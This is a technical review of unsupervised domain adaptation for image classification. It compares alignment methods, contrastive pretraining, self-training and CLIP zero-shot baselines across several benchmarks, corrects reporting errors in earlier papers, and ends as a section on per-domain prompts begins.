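The newer methods did worse than CDAN (2018). MDD (2019) fell below source-only training on both backbones. With Swin-L, it classified 2.8% of quick drawings correctly, compared with 11.2% without adaptation. MCC had a similar problem with quick drawings but improved accuracy on the other four targets. A possible explanation is that MCC and MDD try to make predictions on the target clearer or more consistent, which is hard to do usefully when nearly nine in ten of the initial predictions are wrong.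 Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, and DANN raised accuracy on quick drawings only slightly, to 13.0%.

These rankings differ from those on ResNets, where MCC was among the best methods. Kim and colleagues concluded that researchers may have fitted adaptation methods to one backbone without noticing. That seems likely, given how many papers tested only on ResNet-50 or ResNet-101. However, Kim and colleagues' tables give single scores without a spread across seeds, so a difference of a point or so is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

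On iWildCam, DANN still lowered accuracy sharply, by 13 points on Swin-L (from 81.4% to 68.4%) and by 15 on ConvNeXt-XL. Swin-L with DANN did worse than a plain ResNet-50, which scored 70.7%. As in the 2021 WILDS tests, the unlabelled images came from different cameras than the test images. Changing class proportions may also have contributed to the drop, since cameras in different places photograph different animals. CDAN left accuracy almost unchanged on Swin-L and raised it by one point on ConvNeXt-XL.

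### An error in the Office-Home figures

Kim and colleagues also report that all five methods badly hurt accuracy when transferring from real photographs to clipart on Office-Home, but this appears to be a mistake. The table behind this claim lists source-only Swin-L at 74.3% on art and 83.4% on clipart, while three other tables in the paper have these two figures the other way round. The ConvNeXt-XL figures are swapped in the same way.

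The reversed order is almost certainly the right one. It appears in three tables, and clipart is harder than art for every other network they trained on real photographs. With the correct baseline, the effect of adaptation on Swin-L looks quite different:

| Method | Art | Clipart |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only, corrected | 83.4 | 74.3 |
| DANN | 87.3 | 79.5 |
| CDAN | 90.1 | 81.9 |
| AFN | 87.4 | 77.6 |
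| MDD | 87.8 | 78.0 |
| MCC | 89.6 | 81.1 |

DANN raised accuracy on clipart by 5.2 points instead of lowering it by 3.9. All five methods improved accuracy on all three Office-Home targets with both backbones. The averages stay the same because the swap only moves numbers between two columns.

*Pick up the PACE* (Liao, Tsiligkaridis and Kulis, 2022) copies the swapped figures into a table, where source-only ConvNeXt-XL appears to be the best of Kim and colleagues' models on clipart. It also cites their study as evidence that adaptation can do worse than source-only training on some tasks. That is still true of DANN on iWildCam and MDD on DomainNet, but not of any method on Office-Home.

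### How much the gain shrinks

Kim and colleagues ran only two of their five adaptation methods on a ResNet, and only to compare hyperparameter settings, so their results are little evidence of whether gains shrink as backbones improve. Kalluri and colleagues tested this directly by running several methods on their five similar-sized networks in one codebase. They measured relative gain, the increase in accuracy divided by the source-only accuracy.

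The best method's relative gain when adapting from real photographs to clipart was 20% with ResNet-50, 10% with DeiT and 7% with Swin. The best method's gain from art to product pictures on Office-Home was 18% with ResNet-50 and 8% with Swin. Kalluri and colleagues found the same trend on CUB and VisDA. In additional tests on VisDA, two other methods gained much more with ResNet-50 than with ConvNeXt or DeiT.

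Relative gain makes the decline look larger than it is, because a better backbone raises the denominator. In percentage points, the best gain on clipart fell from about 9 to about 4, and the gain on product pictures from about 10 to 6. The better backbone also left fewer errors to correct, so a fairer measure may be the share of source-only errors that alignment and related methods correct. On clipart this share fell from about 16% to 9%, but on product pictures it was about 21% with either backbone.

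CDAN was the best method for adapting from photographs to clipart with each of the Swin, ConvNeXt and DeiT backbones. It also beat PMTrans, a much newer method designed for vision transformers, when both used DeiT. PMTrans's published results used a transformer, while most of the older methods it was compared with used a ResNet-50, so part of its reported lead came from the backbone.

Kalluri and colleagues used the default settings from the original papers. The experiments on backbones took more than 18,000 GPU hours, and tuning every method would have multiplied that. Researchers had chosen most of these defaults for ResNets, so the smaller gains on newer backbones might partly reflect poor tuning. Kim and colleagues have some evidence against this. They varied CDAN's alignment weight from 0.05 to 5 and MCC's temperature from 1.5 to 3.5, and the best values were the same for small and large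 networks. Accuracy also varied about half as much on Swin-L as on the smaller Swin-S. But they checked only one source-target pair, photographs to clipart on Office-Home.

Another limitation is that Kalluri and colleagues stopped each training run at its best accuracy on the test set, which probably inflates the gains. This oracle selection requires target labels. When Musgrave and colleagues selected models without target labels on a smaller DomainNet, DANN kept none of its gain. The four-point gain on Swin is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a user without target labels should expect.

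Stronger pretraining may make part of this selection problem easier. Kim and colleagues found that for small networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the learning rate with the best source accuracy could give very poor target accuracy on CUB and iWildCam. For the larger networks pretrained on ImageNet-22K, source and target accuracy followed similar trends. These results are for source-only training, not for choosing an alignment weight.

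### Where pretraining data mattered more than adaptation

Adaptation did much worse on GeoPlaces than on DomainNet. Kalluri and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on a million labelled images from each of ImageNet, Places-205 (scenes) and iNaturalist (plants and animals). They trained it further on images of American places and tested it on Asian ones, with and without adaptation. ToAlign focuses alignment on the parts of the features that matter for classification. MemSAC encourages consistent predictions for similar images, and DALN uses the classifier itself as the discriminator.

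| Pretraining data | Source-only | ToAlign | MemSAC | MDD | DALN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 34.6 | 30.4 | 33.0 | 30.8 | 26.9 |
| Places-205 | 42.0 | 34.9 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 36.2 |
| iNaturalist | 31.5 | 26.8 | 30.0 | 26.8 | 24.7 |

All four methods lowered accuracy with all three kinds of pretraining, by between 1.5 and 7.7 points. Pretraining on scenes from Places-205 instead of ImageNet raised source-only accuracy by more than seven points and needed no Asian images. Kalluri and colleagues removed any Places-205 images that were also in GeoPlaces. The shift resembles the one in FMoW, where alignment also failed to help. Buildings and streets differ between continents in many ways, and some kinds of place may be more common on one continent than another.

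On CUB, by contrast, pretraining and adaptation both helped, and their gains partly added up. Source-only accuracy was 50.2% with ImageNet pretraining and 58.8% with iNaturalist pretraining, and MemSAC raised these to 62.9% and 67.3%. The bird photographs and drawings differ mainly in style, as DomainNet's domains do. Whether adaptation is worthwhile therefore doesn't depend on the backbone alone, since adaptation with the same ResNet-50 improved accuracy under this style shift but reduced it when the continent changed.

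Results were similar with backbones pretrained on ImageNet without labels. Kalluri and colleagues used three networks: a ResNet-50 trained with SwAV, a small vision transformer trained with the contrastive method MoCo, and a larger one trained with MAE, which reconstructs hidden parts of images. On DomainNet's clipart, MemSAC raised accuracy by 8.1 points with SwAV, 3.9 with MoCo and 6.3 with MAE. On GeoPlaces, it raised accuracy by 0.6 points with SwAV but lowered it by 0.8 with MoCo and 1.8 with MAE.

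In Kim and colleagues' source-only tests, pretraining on ImageNet without labels gave little or no advantage over pretraining with them. On DomainNet, a ResNet-50 pretrained with labels averaged 30.2%, compared with 30.7% for the same network with SwAV, 28.0% with MoCo and 23.1% with DINO, which trains a network to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself. On Office-Home, the labelled version led all three by more than seven points. The tests did not cover pretraining that includes images from the target domain.

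### More unlabelled images added little

Kalluri and colleagues tested whether alignment methods improve with more unlabelled target images, as they should if they learn about the target from those images. They trained each method with 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the images, keeping the class proportions constant and averaging over three random samples. When adapting from real photographs to clipart, every method was within one point of its full-set accuracy with a quarter of the images. When adapting from paintings to real photographs, accuracy levelled off at 10% to 15% of the images. The results on VisDA were similar. On GeoPlaces, more unlabelled images rarely helped and sometimes lowered accuracy.

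They also found that the accuracy of the discriminator in DANN and CDAN stopped rising at about a quarter of the data. Once the discriminator can distinguish photographs from clipart, more clipart gives it little new information. That could explain why adversarial methods plateau, but self-training methods, which have no discriminator, levelled off too.

This plateau is compatible with the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, although Kalluri and colleagues argue otherwise because the theory's bound on target error falls as the number of unlabelled examples grows. Sample size only affects the part of the bound that covers the error in estimating the divergence from a finite sample. When this error is already small, more images can't lower the bound much further, and the other terms remain, including the best joint error.

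Adding labelled source data helped much more than adding unlabelled target data. When Kalluri and colleagues doubled the labelled photographs from half to all of the source set, accuracy on clipart rose by about nine points on average across the adaptation methods. Doubling the unlabelled clipart added less than half a point. For someone who already has a few thousand target images, labelling more source data will probably improve accuracy more than collecting more unlabelled target data.

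### Domain-adversarial transformers on VisDA

With newer backbones, alignment looks best on VisDA. Cheng and colleagues compared several methods on ViT-B/16, with renderings as the source and COCO photographs as the target. TVT and SDAT both use a domain discriminator. TVT adapts this approach to transformers, and SDAT changes the optimization to make adversarial training more stable. MIC trains the network to make the same prediction when part of an image is hidden. FPS, Cheng and colleagues' own method, keeps the backbone frozen. The table gives the average accuracy (%) over 12 classes and the accuracy for four of them.

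| Method | Average | Person | Bicycle | Truck | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 67.1 | 10.3 | 48.1 | 35.5 | 86.6 |
| TVT | 83.9 | 76.4 | 85.6 | 55.7 | 77.5 |
| SDAT | 88.4 | 85.5 | 88.4 | 65.4 | 80.9 |
| FPS | 89.5 | 79.6 | 91.0 | 68.2 | 84.4 |
| MIC | 92.8 | 89.8 | 93.3 | 68.0 | 86.5 |

SDAT's lead over source-only training is 21 points, far more than any alignment method gained on DomainNet. About three quarters of that lead comes from the person, skateboard, bicycle and knife classes. The source-only network classified only one in ten images of people correctly, much as AlexNet had in 2017. Its accuracy was already above 94% on planes, motorcycles and trains, where SDAT made no improvement. SDAT was almost six points worse than source-only training on buses.

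SDAT's gain was larger on ResNet-101, where accuracy rose from 52.4% to 84.3%. But ResNet-101 also made more errors to begin with, and SDAT reduced errors by about two thirds on both backbones. On Office-Home, SDAT gained 12.6 points with ResNet-50 and 5.6 with the transformer, reducing errors by 31% and 26%. In these comparisons, alignment removed almost as large a share of the errors on the newer backbone as on the older one.

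The source-only scores may be too low, however. Cheng and colleagues took them from earlier work. When they trained a linear classifier on frozen ResNet-101 features, using only the renderings' labels, it averaged 67.7% on VisDA, 15 points above the published source-only network. They standardized the features using both domains, so this baseline made slight use of the target images. The result still suggests that fine-tuning on renderings can damage features that would have worked on photographs. If the same is true of ViT-B/16, part of SDAT's 21-point gain comes from recovering accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

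### Adapting only the classifier

FPS builds on this idea. Cheng and colleagues extract the features once and train only a linear classifier on them, so the source and target features never become more alike. The training loss combines a supervised term on the source labels with the two entropy terms of the information maximization score, which favor confident and varied predictions on the target images. Another term penalizes predictions that change when the network combines the parts of an image with random weights.

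With frozen ResNet-101 features, the two entropy terms raised VisDA accuracy from 67.7% to 84.2%. Much of what adversarial alignment achieves on VisDA is therefore possible without changing the features. With ViT-B/16, the full method scored 89.5%, about one percentage point above SDAT. Encouraging predictions to cover all classes equally could do harm if some classes are rare in the target, so Cheng and colleagues give less weight to images in dense regions of the feature space, because they expect those images to belong to common classes.

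In another test, they trained linear classifiers on frozen features using labels from both domains. These were more accurate than existing adaptation methods on most source-target pairs. A real user wouldn't have the target labels, but the result shows that the classes were already separable in both domains and that the source classifier's boundaries were in the wrong places. Johansson and colleagues had found the same with DANN's features on digits.

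They also varied how much of a ResNet-50 they adapted from art to product pictures. Training only the classifier gave 80.0% on the target, adapting the last block as well gave 79.3%, and adapting the whole network gave 77.4%. All three had source accuracy above 99%. MIC's 92.8% on VisDA shows that updating the features can still help, given a suitable loss. But anyone who compares alignment only with full fine-tuning may be using the weaker baseline. Gardès and colleagues' results with DINOv3 on satellite images had the same problem.

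### CORAL on frozen modern features

Liao and colleagues tested CORAL in its original linear form on seven pretrained versions of ConvNeXt-XL and Swin-L. They froze each network, subtracted the mean from the labelled and unlabelled features, and transformed the labelled features $X$ into

$$X' = X\,C_L^{-1/2}\,C_T^{1/2},$$

where $C_L$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of the labelled and the unlabelled target features. The first factor removes the correlations in $X$ and the second adds those of the target. They then trained a linear classifier on $X'$ and refined it by self-training, using only predictions above a confidence threshold. The full method, PACE, averages the predictions of the seven classifiers.

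On Office-Home without target labels, PACE averaged 90.4%, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier method in its comparison, which used Swin-B. With real photographs as the source, PACE averaged 90.0%, against 89.5% for Kim and colleagues' fully fine-tuned ConvNeXt-XL with CDAN. This is a strong result for a method that trains only linear classifiers, though running seven large networks at inference takes a lot of compute.

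Liao and colleagues removed CORAL and self-training in turn to see what CORAL contributed. These tests also used three labelled target images per class, so the adaptation was no longer strictly unsupervised. The DomainNet tests used seven source-target pairs from the 126-class version.

| Training of the classifiers | Office-Home (%) | DomainNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 90.3 | 80.2 |
| CORAL | 89.9 | 79.2 |
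| Self-training | 91.5 | 82.2 |
| CORAL and self-training | 91.6 | 83.0 |

On DomainNet, the paper reports an average accuracy of 78.3% for training with labels only, but the seven scores in that row average 80.2%. CORAL appears to add almost a point over the reported average, but it is a point below the corrected one, and it lowered accuracy on six of the seven pairs. The correction also reduces self-training's gain from 3.9 points to 2.0.

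Liao and colleagues note that after CORAL transforms the features, no linear classifier can separate the labelled set from the target. But that doesn't make the individual classes match. Self-training partly corrects this by moving the classifier's boundaries. On DomainNet, self-training scored 0.8 points higher after CORAL than without it, and most of that gain came from the two pairs with sketches as the target. On Office-Home the gain was only 0.1 points.

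An alternative closer to DANN trains a linear discriminator, removes the direction in feature space that the discriminator relies on, and repeats this 30 times. Within PACE, its accuracy was similar to CORAL's.

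## Contrastive pretraining: transfer without aligned domains

Most of the backbones compared so far were pretrained on ImageNet or another general collection. Pretraining can also include unlabelled target images, and SwAV pretrained this way beat DANN on Camelyon17's tissue slides. Shen and colleagues found that such pretraining can work as well as domain-adversarial training even though the source and target features remain easy to tell apart, which counts against the usual argument for alignment.

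### Pretraining on both domains

Sagawa and colleagues used the same procedure with SwAV on WILDS, pretraining a network without labels and then fine-tuning it on the labelled source images. Here the pretraining uses both source and target images. The training code makes several altered copies of each image by cropping, flipping, recolouring and blurring it, and some crops keep only 8% of the picture. The network learns features that are similar for copies of the same image and dissimilar for copies of different images.

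Shen and colleagues tested this on the 40-class DomainNet, on Living-17 and Entity-30 (whose source and target contain different subtypes of each class), and on a shift between STL-10 and CIFAR-10, two sets of small photographs. They pretrained with SwAV for the first three and with SimCLR, a similar method, for the last. No method started from ImageNet weights, so the results don't show what contrastive pretraining or DANN would add to a pretrained backbone. In the table, "strong" augmentation means the augmentations used in contrastive pretraining, and SENTRY is a self-training method. The scores are target accuracies (%).

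| Method | Augmentation | DomainNet, 12 pairs | Living-17 | Entity-30 | STL-10 to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Standard | 26.7 | 60.2 | 52.7 | 44.8 |
| ERM | Strong | 37.7 | 63.3 | 52.5 | 57.4 |
| DANN | Standard | 38.4 | 65.6 | 57.5 | 46.8 |
| DANN | Strong | 45.8 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| SENTRY | Standard | 31.6 | 75.5 | 56.1 | 53.8 |
| SENTRY | Strong | 25.8 | 74.5 | 58.9 | 43.7 |
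| Contrastive pretraining | Strong | 44.9 | 75.1 | 62.0 | 75.4 |
| The same with extra domains | Strong | 51.7 | 82.0 | 65.9 | – |

DANN trails SwAV by 6.5 points on DomainNet with standard augmentation but matches it when both use SwAV's augmentation. DANN also beats ERM by eight points on DomainNet and Living-17 when both use strong augmentation, so alignment helped these networks. Contrastive pretraining beats DANN by about four points on Living-17 and Entity-30 and by 20 on CIFAR-10. However, DIRT-T, an older method that adds an entropy penalty and self-training to DANN, had already reached 75.3% on CIFAR-10.

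The version with extra domains pretrains once on unlabelled images from a wider set of domains, then fine-tunes on one of them. It saw more data than the other methods, so its lead can't be credited to the algorithm alone. It has a practical advantage, though, because one pretrained network can serve many source-target pairs, whereas DANN needs a new training run for each pair.

Shen and colleagues chose DANN's settings by target accuracy, separately for each DomainNet pair, but tuned SwAV only once, without labels. They also trained DANN for nearly twice as many epochs. The longer training made little difference on DomainNet, since DANN still scored 45.0% when training lengths were matched, but the use of target labels may matter more.

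The tie on DomainNet also hides large differences between targets. Averaging the three pairs that share each target gives these accuracies (%), all with strong augmentation:

| Target | ERM | DANN | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 36.7 | 46.2 | 59.9 |
| Paintings | 33.2 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Sketches | 37.7 | 48.3 | 39.2 |
| Clipart | 43.3 | 50.5 | 42.3 |

DANN beat ERM by 5 to 11 points on every target. SwAV beat ERM by 23 points on photographs but by almost nothing on sketches, and it did slightly worse than ERM on clipart. When the labelled data were photographs and the target was sketches, DANN did about 10 points better than SwAV.

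The choice of contrastive method matters too. MoCo-V3 averaged 41.6% on DomainNet, while MoCo-V2 averaged only 32.9%, which was below ERM with strong augmentation. Shen and colleagues tuned neither method.

Contrastive pretraining helps only if it includes target images. On Living-17, SwAV scored 62.7% when pretrained on source images only, 70.4% when pretrained on target images only, and 75.1% when pretrained on both. ERM with strong augmentation scored 63.3%, so contrastive pretraining on source images alone did not improve on it.

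### How separable the domains stay

To measure how far apart the domains were, Shen and colleagues took images of one class from two domains and trained a linear classifier on the features to tell the domains apart. On DomainNet, its average error was 13.6% with DANN's features and 7.5% with SwAV's. Guessing would give about 50%. With CLIP the error was 4.6%, but they fine-tuned CLIP for this test and froze the other two networks, so that figure isn't directly comparable.

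DANN's features were therefore also far from aligned. With these errors, the usual proxy for the distance between domains, $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, is about 1.45 for DANN and 1.70 for SwAV, out of a maximum of 2. DANN gained eight points over ERM while reducing separability only modestly.

Two domains were about as easy to tell apart in SwAV's features as two classes, for which the average error was 7.0%. Features like these are also not subject to the lower bound on error that applies to aligned features when class proportions change.

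### A graph of four images

Shen and colleagues use four images to explain why a classifier trained on one domain can work on another that the network represents very differently. The images are a sketch and a photo of a clock, and a sketch and a photo of a butterfly. Only the sketches have labels.

Random alterations can make images resemble each other. Removing the colour from a photo makes it look more like a sketch, and a small crop of a butterfly may be hard to tell from part of a clock. For any two of the four images, let $p$ be the probability that two altered copies of a single original come out looking like those two images. It takes four values:

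- $p_{cd}$ when the images share both class and domain;
- $p_c$ when they share only the class;
- $p_d$ when they share only the domain;
- $p_0$ when they share neither.

These probabilities form a 4 × 4 matrix. The analysis uses a contrastive loss that is easier to study than SwAV's,

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x)^\top\phi(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(x)^\top\phi(x'))^2\big],$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are altered copies of one original and $x'$ is a random image. The first term rewards similar features for the two copies, and the second penalizes overlap between the features of random images. An encoder with $k$ features minimizes this loss by keeping the $k$ eigenvectors of the matrix with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a pattern of signs over the four images. The last two columns give the eigenvalues for two illustrative sets of probabilities. Case A has $p_{cd}=0.10$, $p_c=0.06$,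 $p_d=0.05$ and $p_0=0.04$. Case B has 0.10, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.05.

| Feature | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | $p_{cd}+p_c+p_d+p_0$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | $p_{cd}+p_c-p_d-p_0$ | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | $p_{cd}+p_d-p_c-p_0$ | 0.05 | 0.09 |
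| Mixed | + | − | − | + | $p_{cd}+p_0-p_c-p_d$ | 0.03 | 0.05 |

In case A, an encoder with three features drops the mixed one. The two sketches have the same constant and domain features, so a regularized classifier trained on them relies only on the class feature. That feature has the same sign for clock photos as for clock sketches, so the classifier labels both photos correctly. The domain feature still separates sketches from photos perfectly, so the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is as large as possible. The bound therefore guarantees nothing, although the target error is zero.

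In case B, the class feature has the smallest eigenvalue, so the encoder drops it and keeps the mixed feature. On the sketches, the mixed feature matches the class feature, so the classifier makes no source errors. But the mixed feature's sign is reversed on the photos, so the classifier mislabels both.

In this example, deleting the domain feature would align the source and target features perfectly in both cases. This would not change any predictions in case A. In case B, clock sketches would have the same features as butterfly photos, and the classifier would still get both photos wrong. DANN can also change the other features, so it might do better or worse than deletion.

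### What the theory proves

Theorem 1 in the paper extends the example to many classes, with $n$ images of each class in each domain. It assumes that alterations link each pair of images at random, with the same four probabilities. Links must be most likely between images that share class and domain, and least likely between images that share neither. With enough images, the target error of a linear classifier trained on the source features then shrinks, with high probability, in proportion to $1/n$. The guarantee gets weaker as $p_c$ or $p_d$ approaches $p_0$. Another result shows that a linear classifier on the same features can identify the domain, with an error that shrinks as $n$ grows.

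Proposition 3 compares the methods on eight images, two from the source and six from the target. Alterations of the source images can reach only four of the target images. ERM's loss doesn't constrain predictions on the other two, so a classifier can minimize it and still get both wrong, for a target error of one third. DANN can minimize its loss with the same error by swapping the features of those two images. Contrastive pretraining gets all six right because alterations link the two images to target images that the source does reach. Other minimizers of the ERM and DANN losses also classify all six correctly, so the proposition doesn't show that training with either loss would lead to these errors.

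Shen and colleagues describe their setup as highly stylized. In real data, some pairs of classes are more alike than others, links aren't independent, and classes aren't equally common. Their proof covers a linear classifier on frozen features, but they fine-tuned the whole network in most of their experiments.

### Measuring the links on real images

To estimate the link probabilities in DomainNet, Shen and colleagues trained networks to tell apart altered images from two groups, such as clock photos and clock sketches. They used the test error as the estimate because groups that overlap more are harder to separate. The average error was 27.4% for the same class in different domains, 32.9% for different classes in one domain, and 25.1% when both differed. The theory's condition therefore held, though the error for the same class was only about two points higher than the error when both differed.

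They then fitted a formula to SwAV's accuracy on the 12 DomainNet pairs,

$$\text{accuracy}\approx\left(\frac{p_c}{p_0}\right)^{w_1}\left(\frac{p_d}{p_0}\right)^{w_2},$$

after expressing each accuracy as a gain over the worst pair with the same target. The best fit had $w_1=14.9$ and $w_2=2.7$, with an $R^2$ of 0.78. For DANN, $R^2$ was between 0.23 and 0.51, so the link probabilities say more about contrastive pretraining than about alignment. But 12 points are few for a formula with two fitted exponents, and the two directions between a pair of domains share the same estimates of $p_c$ and $p_0$.

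An experiment on four classes of Living-17 gives more direct evidence. Shen and colleagues pretrained only on the images whose domain a classifier could identify most confidently, which removed the images that best connect the domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

They also checked whether class and domain occupy separate directions in SwAV's features, as in case A. On DomainNet, the weights of linear class and domain classifiers had an average cosine similarity of 0.018, close to zero. Classifiers for the same class, trained separately on source and target labels, had a similarity of 0.19, so the directions that identify a class in the two domains are related but far from identical.

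### Where pretraining did not transfer

*Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) tested the explanation on two WILDS datasets. After SwAV pretraining, accuracy at Camelyon17's target hospital rose from 65.2% to 91.4%, while macro F1 on iWildCam's new cameras rose only from 30.4 to 31.2. The Camelyon17 gain is much larger than the nine points Sagawa and colleagues found, probably because Qu and Xie's ERM baseline used no augmentation.

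Qu and Xie estimated the link probabilities in the same way and attribute the difference between the datasets to them:

| Dataset | Same class, different domain | Different class, same domain | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 |

Camelyon17 meets both parts of the condition. iWildCam violates it because images of different species from the same camera have a slightly lower value than images that differ in both species and camera.

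This is weak support for the theory. The violation is only 0.005, and a later proof that Shen and colleagues cite requires only that images of the same class in different domains have a higher value than images that differ in both. iWildCam meets that requirement by a wider margin than Camelyon17. The DomainNet formula would also favour iWildCam, because it puts most of its weight on the ratio of these two values, which is 1.5 on iWildCam and 1.05 on Camelyon17. Some other difference between the datasets probably matters more, possibly that iWildCam's unlabelled images don't come from the test cameras.

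Qu and Xie propose keeping the general pretraining but fine-tuning with augmentations designed for the particular shift. For iWildCam, they cut out animals and pasted them onto backgrounds from other cameras that had recorded the same species. For Camelyon17, they varied the colours of the tissue stains. On these two datasets and two astronomy tasks, the combination beat both standard fine-tuning and targeted augmentation without pretraining. Targeted augmentation alone also beat ERM on all four and used no unlabelled target data, so a user who knows what the shift is can start with it.

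### Adding self-training

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, found that contrastive features transfer imperfectly. On the target, a classifier trained on these features with source labels did clearly worse than one trained with target labels, though self-training narrowed the gap.

They trained ResNets from random weights on eight datasets and chose hyperparameters by accuracy on held-out source data, without target labels. The combined method pretrains on source and target images, mostly with SwAV, then runs FixMatch on the same images. The table gives target accuracy (%) for five of the datasets and the average over all eight.

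| Method | Living-17 | Entity-30 | FMoW | VisDA | Office-Home | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.3 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 9.5 | 48.9 |
| Self-training | 71.3 | 66.4 | 56.8 | 38.0 | 10.5 | 57.0 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 74.1 | 66.0 | 61.8 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 62.4 |
| Both | 82.2 | 72.0 | 65.3 | 70.1 | 27.1 | 67.6 |

Adding self-training to contrastive pretraining raised accuracy on all eight datasets, by 5.2 points on average. When the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same distribution, self-training added only 0.8 points, so the larger gain seems specific to distribution shift.

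To see what each method contributed, Garg and colleagues froze the networks and trained new linear classifiers on target labels. Accuracy was about 14 points higher on contrastively pretrained features than on the others. Self-training barely changed the accuracy of these classifiers, but it brought classifiers trained on source labels closer to that accuracy.

They use a simple model to explain what each method contributes. Some features predict the class in both domains, while others predict it only in the source and are noise in the target. Contrastive pretraining strengthens the shared features but doesn't remove the source-only ones, so a classifier trained on source labels still uses both. Self-training can then remove the reliance on source-only features if most of the initial pseudo-labels are right. If self-training starts from an ordinary ERM classifier, the pseudo-labels may be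 too inaccurate, and it then reinforces the mistakes until accuracy is close to chance.

Two conditions make these gains less meaningful in practice. Garg and colleagues assume that source and target have the same class proportions, which is often false in deployment. They also train from random weights, which severely hurts accuracy on small datasets. The combined method reached 27.1% on Office-Home, while an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned only on source data averaged about 63% in Musgrave and colleagues' tests. The two figures cover different source-target pairs, but that can't account for a gap this large. With only a few thousand images per domain, general pretraining is clearly the better starting point.

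### Adding alignment

Gardès and colleagues came close to testing alignment after this kind of pretraining in their experiments with DINOv3, although that model was trained on a general image collection. Neither DANN nor CORAL clearly beat a small classifier on DINOv3's frozen features.

*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds alignment during pretraining instead. Its method, JCAR, trains on unlabelled source and target images with a contrastive loss and a DANN-style discriminator. It then freezes the features and trains a classifier on source labels.

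JCAR's results were mixed when training started from random weights. A ResNet with JCAR averaged 24.7% over six Office-31 pairs, compared with 15.3% for ERM and 29.1% for DANN. JCAR beat DANN on four of the pairs but lost by 16 to 19 points on the other two. On six Office-Home pairs it averaged 7.4%, below both ERM (9.7%) and DANN (9.3%). Differences between scores this low are weak evidence of how the methods would compare in a model that anyone would use.

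A pretrained vision transformer did better without JCAR than with it on all 18 single-source pairs from Office-31, Office-Home and DomainNet. Its average on the six DomainNet pairs was 44.2% without JCAR and 37.1% with it.

Jiao and colleagues did not test contrastive pretraining without the discriminator, so the drop can't be attributed to alignment alone. Their batches may also have been too small. Contrastive losses of this kind compare each image with the others in its batch, and JCAR used batches of 8 or 16 images, while Shen and colleagues used 512 for SwAV.

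## Alignment on top of CLIP and other image-text models

All the adaptation methods so far learn their classes from source labels. CLIP can classify images without these labels because it has learned to match images with text and only needs the class names. Alignment on top of CLIP therefore has to beat both ordinary training on the source and CLIP with no training on the task.

### Classifying from class names

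CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a piece of text into vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained both on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, pulling the vectors of matching pairs together and pushing the others apart. To sort sketches into $K$ classes, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a clock". If $v$ is the vector of an image and $t_k$ the vector of the prompt for class $k$, CLIP's probability for that class is

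$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(v,t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(v,t_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. The prediction is the class whose prompt is most similar to the image. This is zero-shot classification, and it uses neither source nor target images.

The table compares CLIP's zero-shot accuracy (%) with strong UDA results from networks trained only on images. The CLIP scores for Office-Home and VisDA come from the survey *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), and those for the five DomainNet styles other than real photographs come from *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The image-only scores come from *Prompt-based Distribution Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Feng and colleagues, 2023), *SPACE* (Manesco, Jodas and colleagues, 2026) and, for MIC,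 Cheng and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Architecture | Zero-shot CLIP | Image-only UDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | ResNet-50 | 71.8 | 72.7 (FixBi) |
| Office-Home | ViT-B/16 | 82.4 | 85.4 (SSRT) |
| VisDA | ResNet-101 | 84.4 | 88.0 (AaD) |
| VisDA | ViT-B/16 | 88.9 | 92.8 (MIC) |
| DomainNet, five targets | ViT-B/16 or DeiT-B/16 | 51.3 | 45.6 (CDTrans) |

On Office-Home and VisDA, the image-only methods are one to four points better than CLIP, but they need source labels and a separate adaptation run for each target. On DomainNet, CLIP is almost six points ahead of CDTrans. It also matches the 51.2% that Kim and colleagues got from CDAN on ConvNeXt-XL, a much larger network.

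A weak DANN baseline can exaggerate CLIP's lead over DANN. *Domain Adaptation via Prompt Learning* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists DANN at 57.6% on Office-Home and zero-shot CLIP at 72.0%, both with a ResNet-50. Musgrave and colleagues' better-tuned DANN reached 68.1% when they selected models using target labels, so at least part of the 14-point gap comes from an old, weak run of DANN.

The zero-shot baseline also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Feng and colleagues added the name of the style to the prompt, such as "infograph" or "quickdraw", the DomainNet average rose from 51.3% to 54.3%, with gains of 3.9 points on infographics and 4.6 on quick drawings. Zero-shot averages over all six DomainNet domains also differ between papers, even with the same ViT-B/16 encoder: Feng and colleagues report 53.1%, while two tables in Li and colleagues' survey give 56.2% and 57.5%.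 An adaptation method that gains three or four points over another paper's zero-shot figure may therefore be no better than a well-worded prompt.

### Separate prompts for each domain

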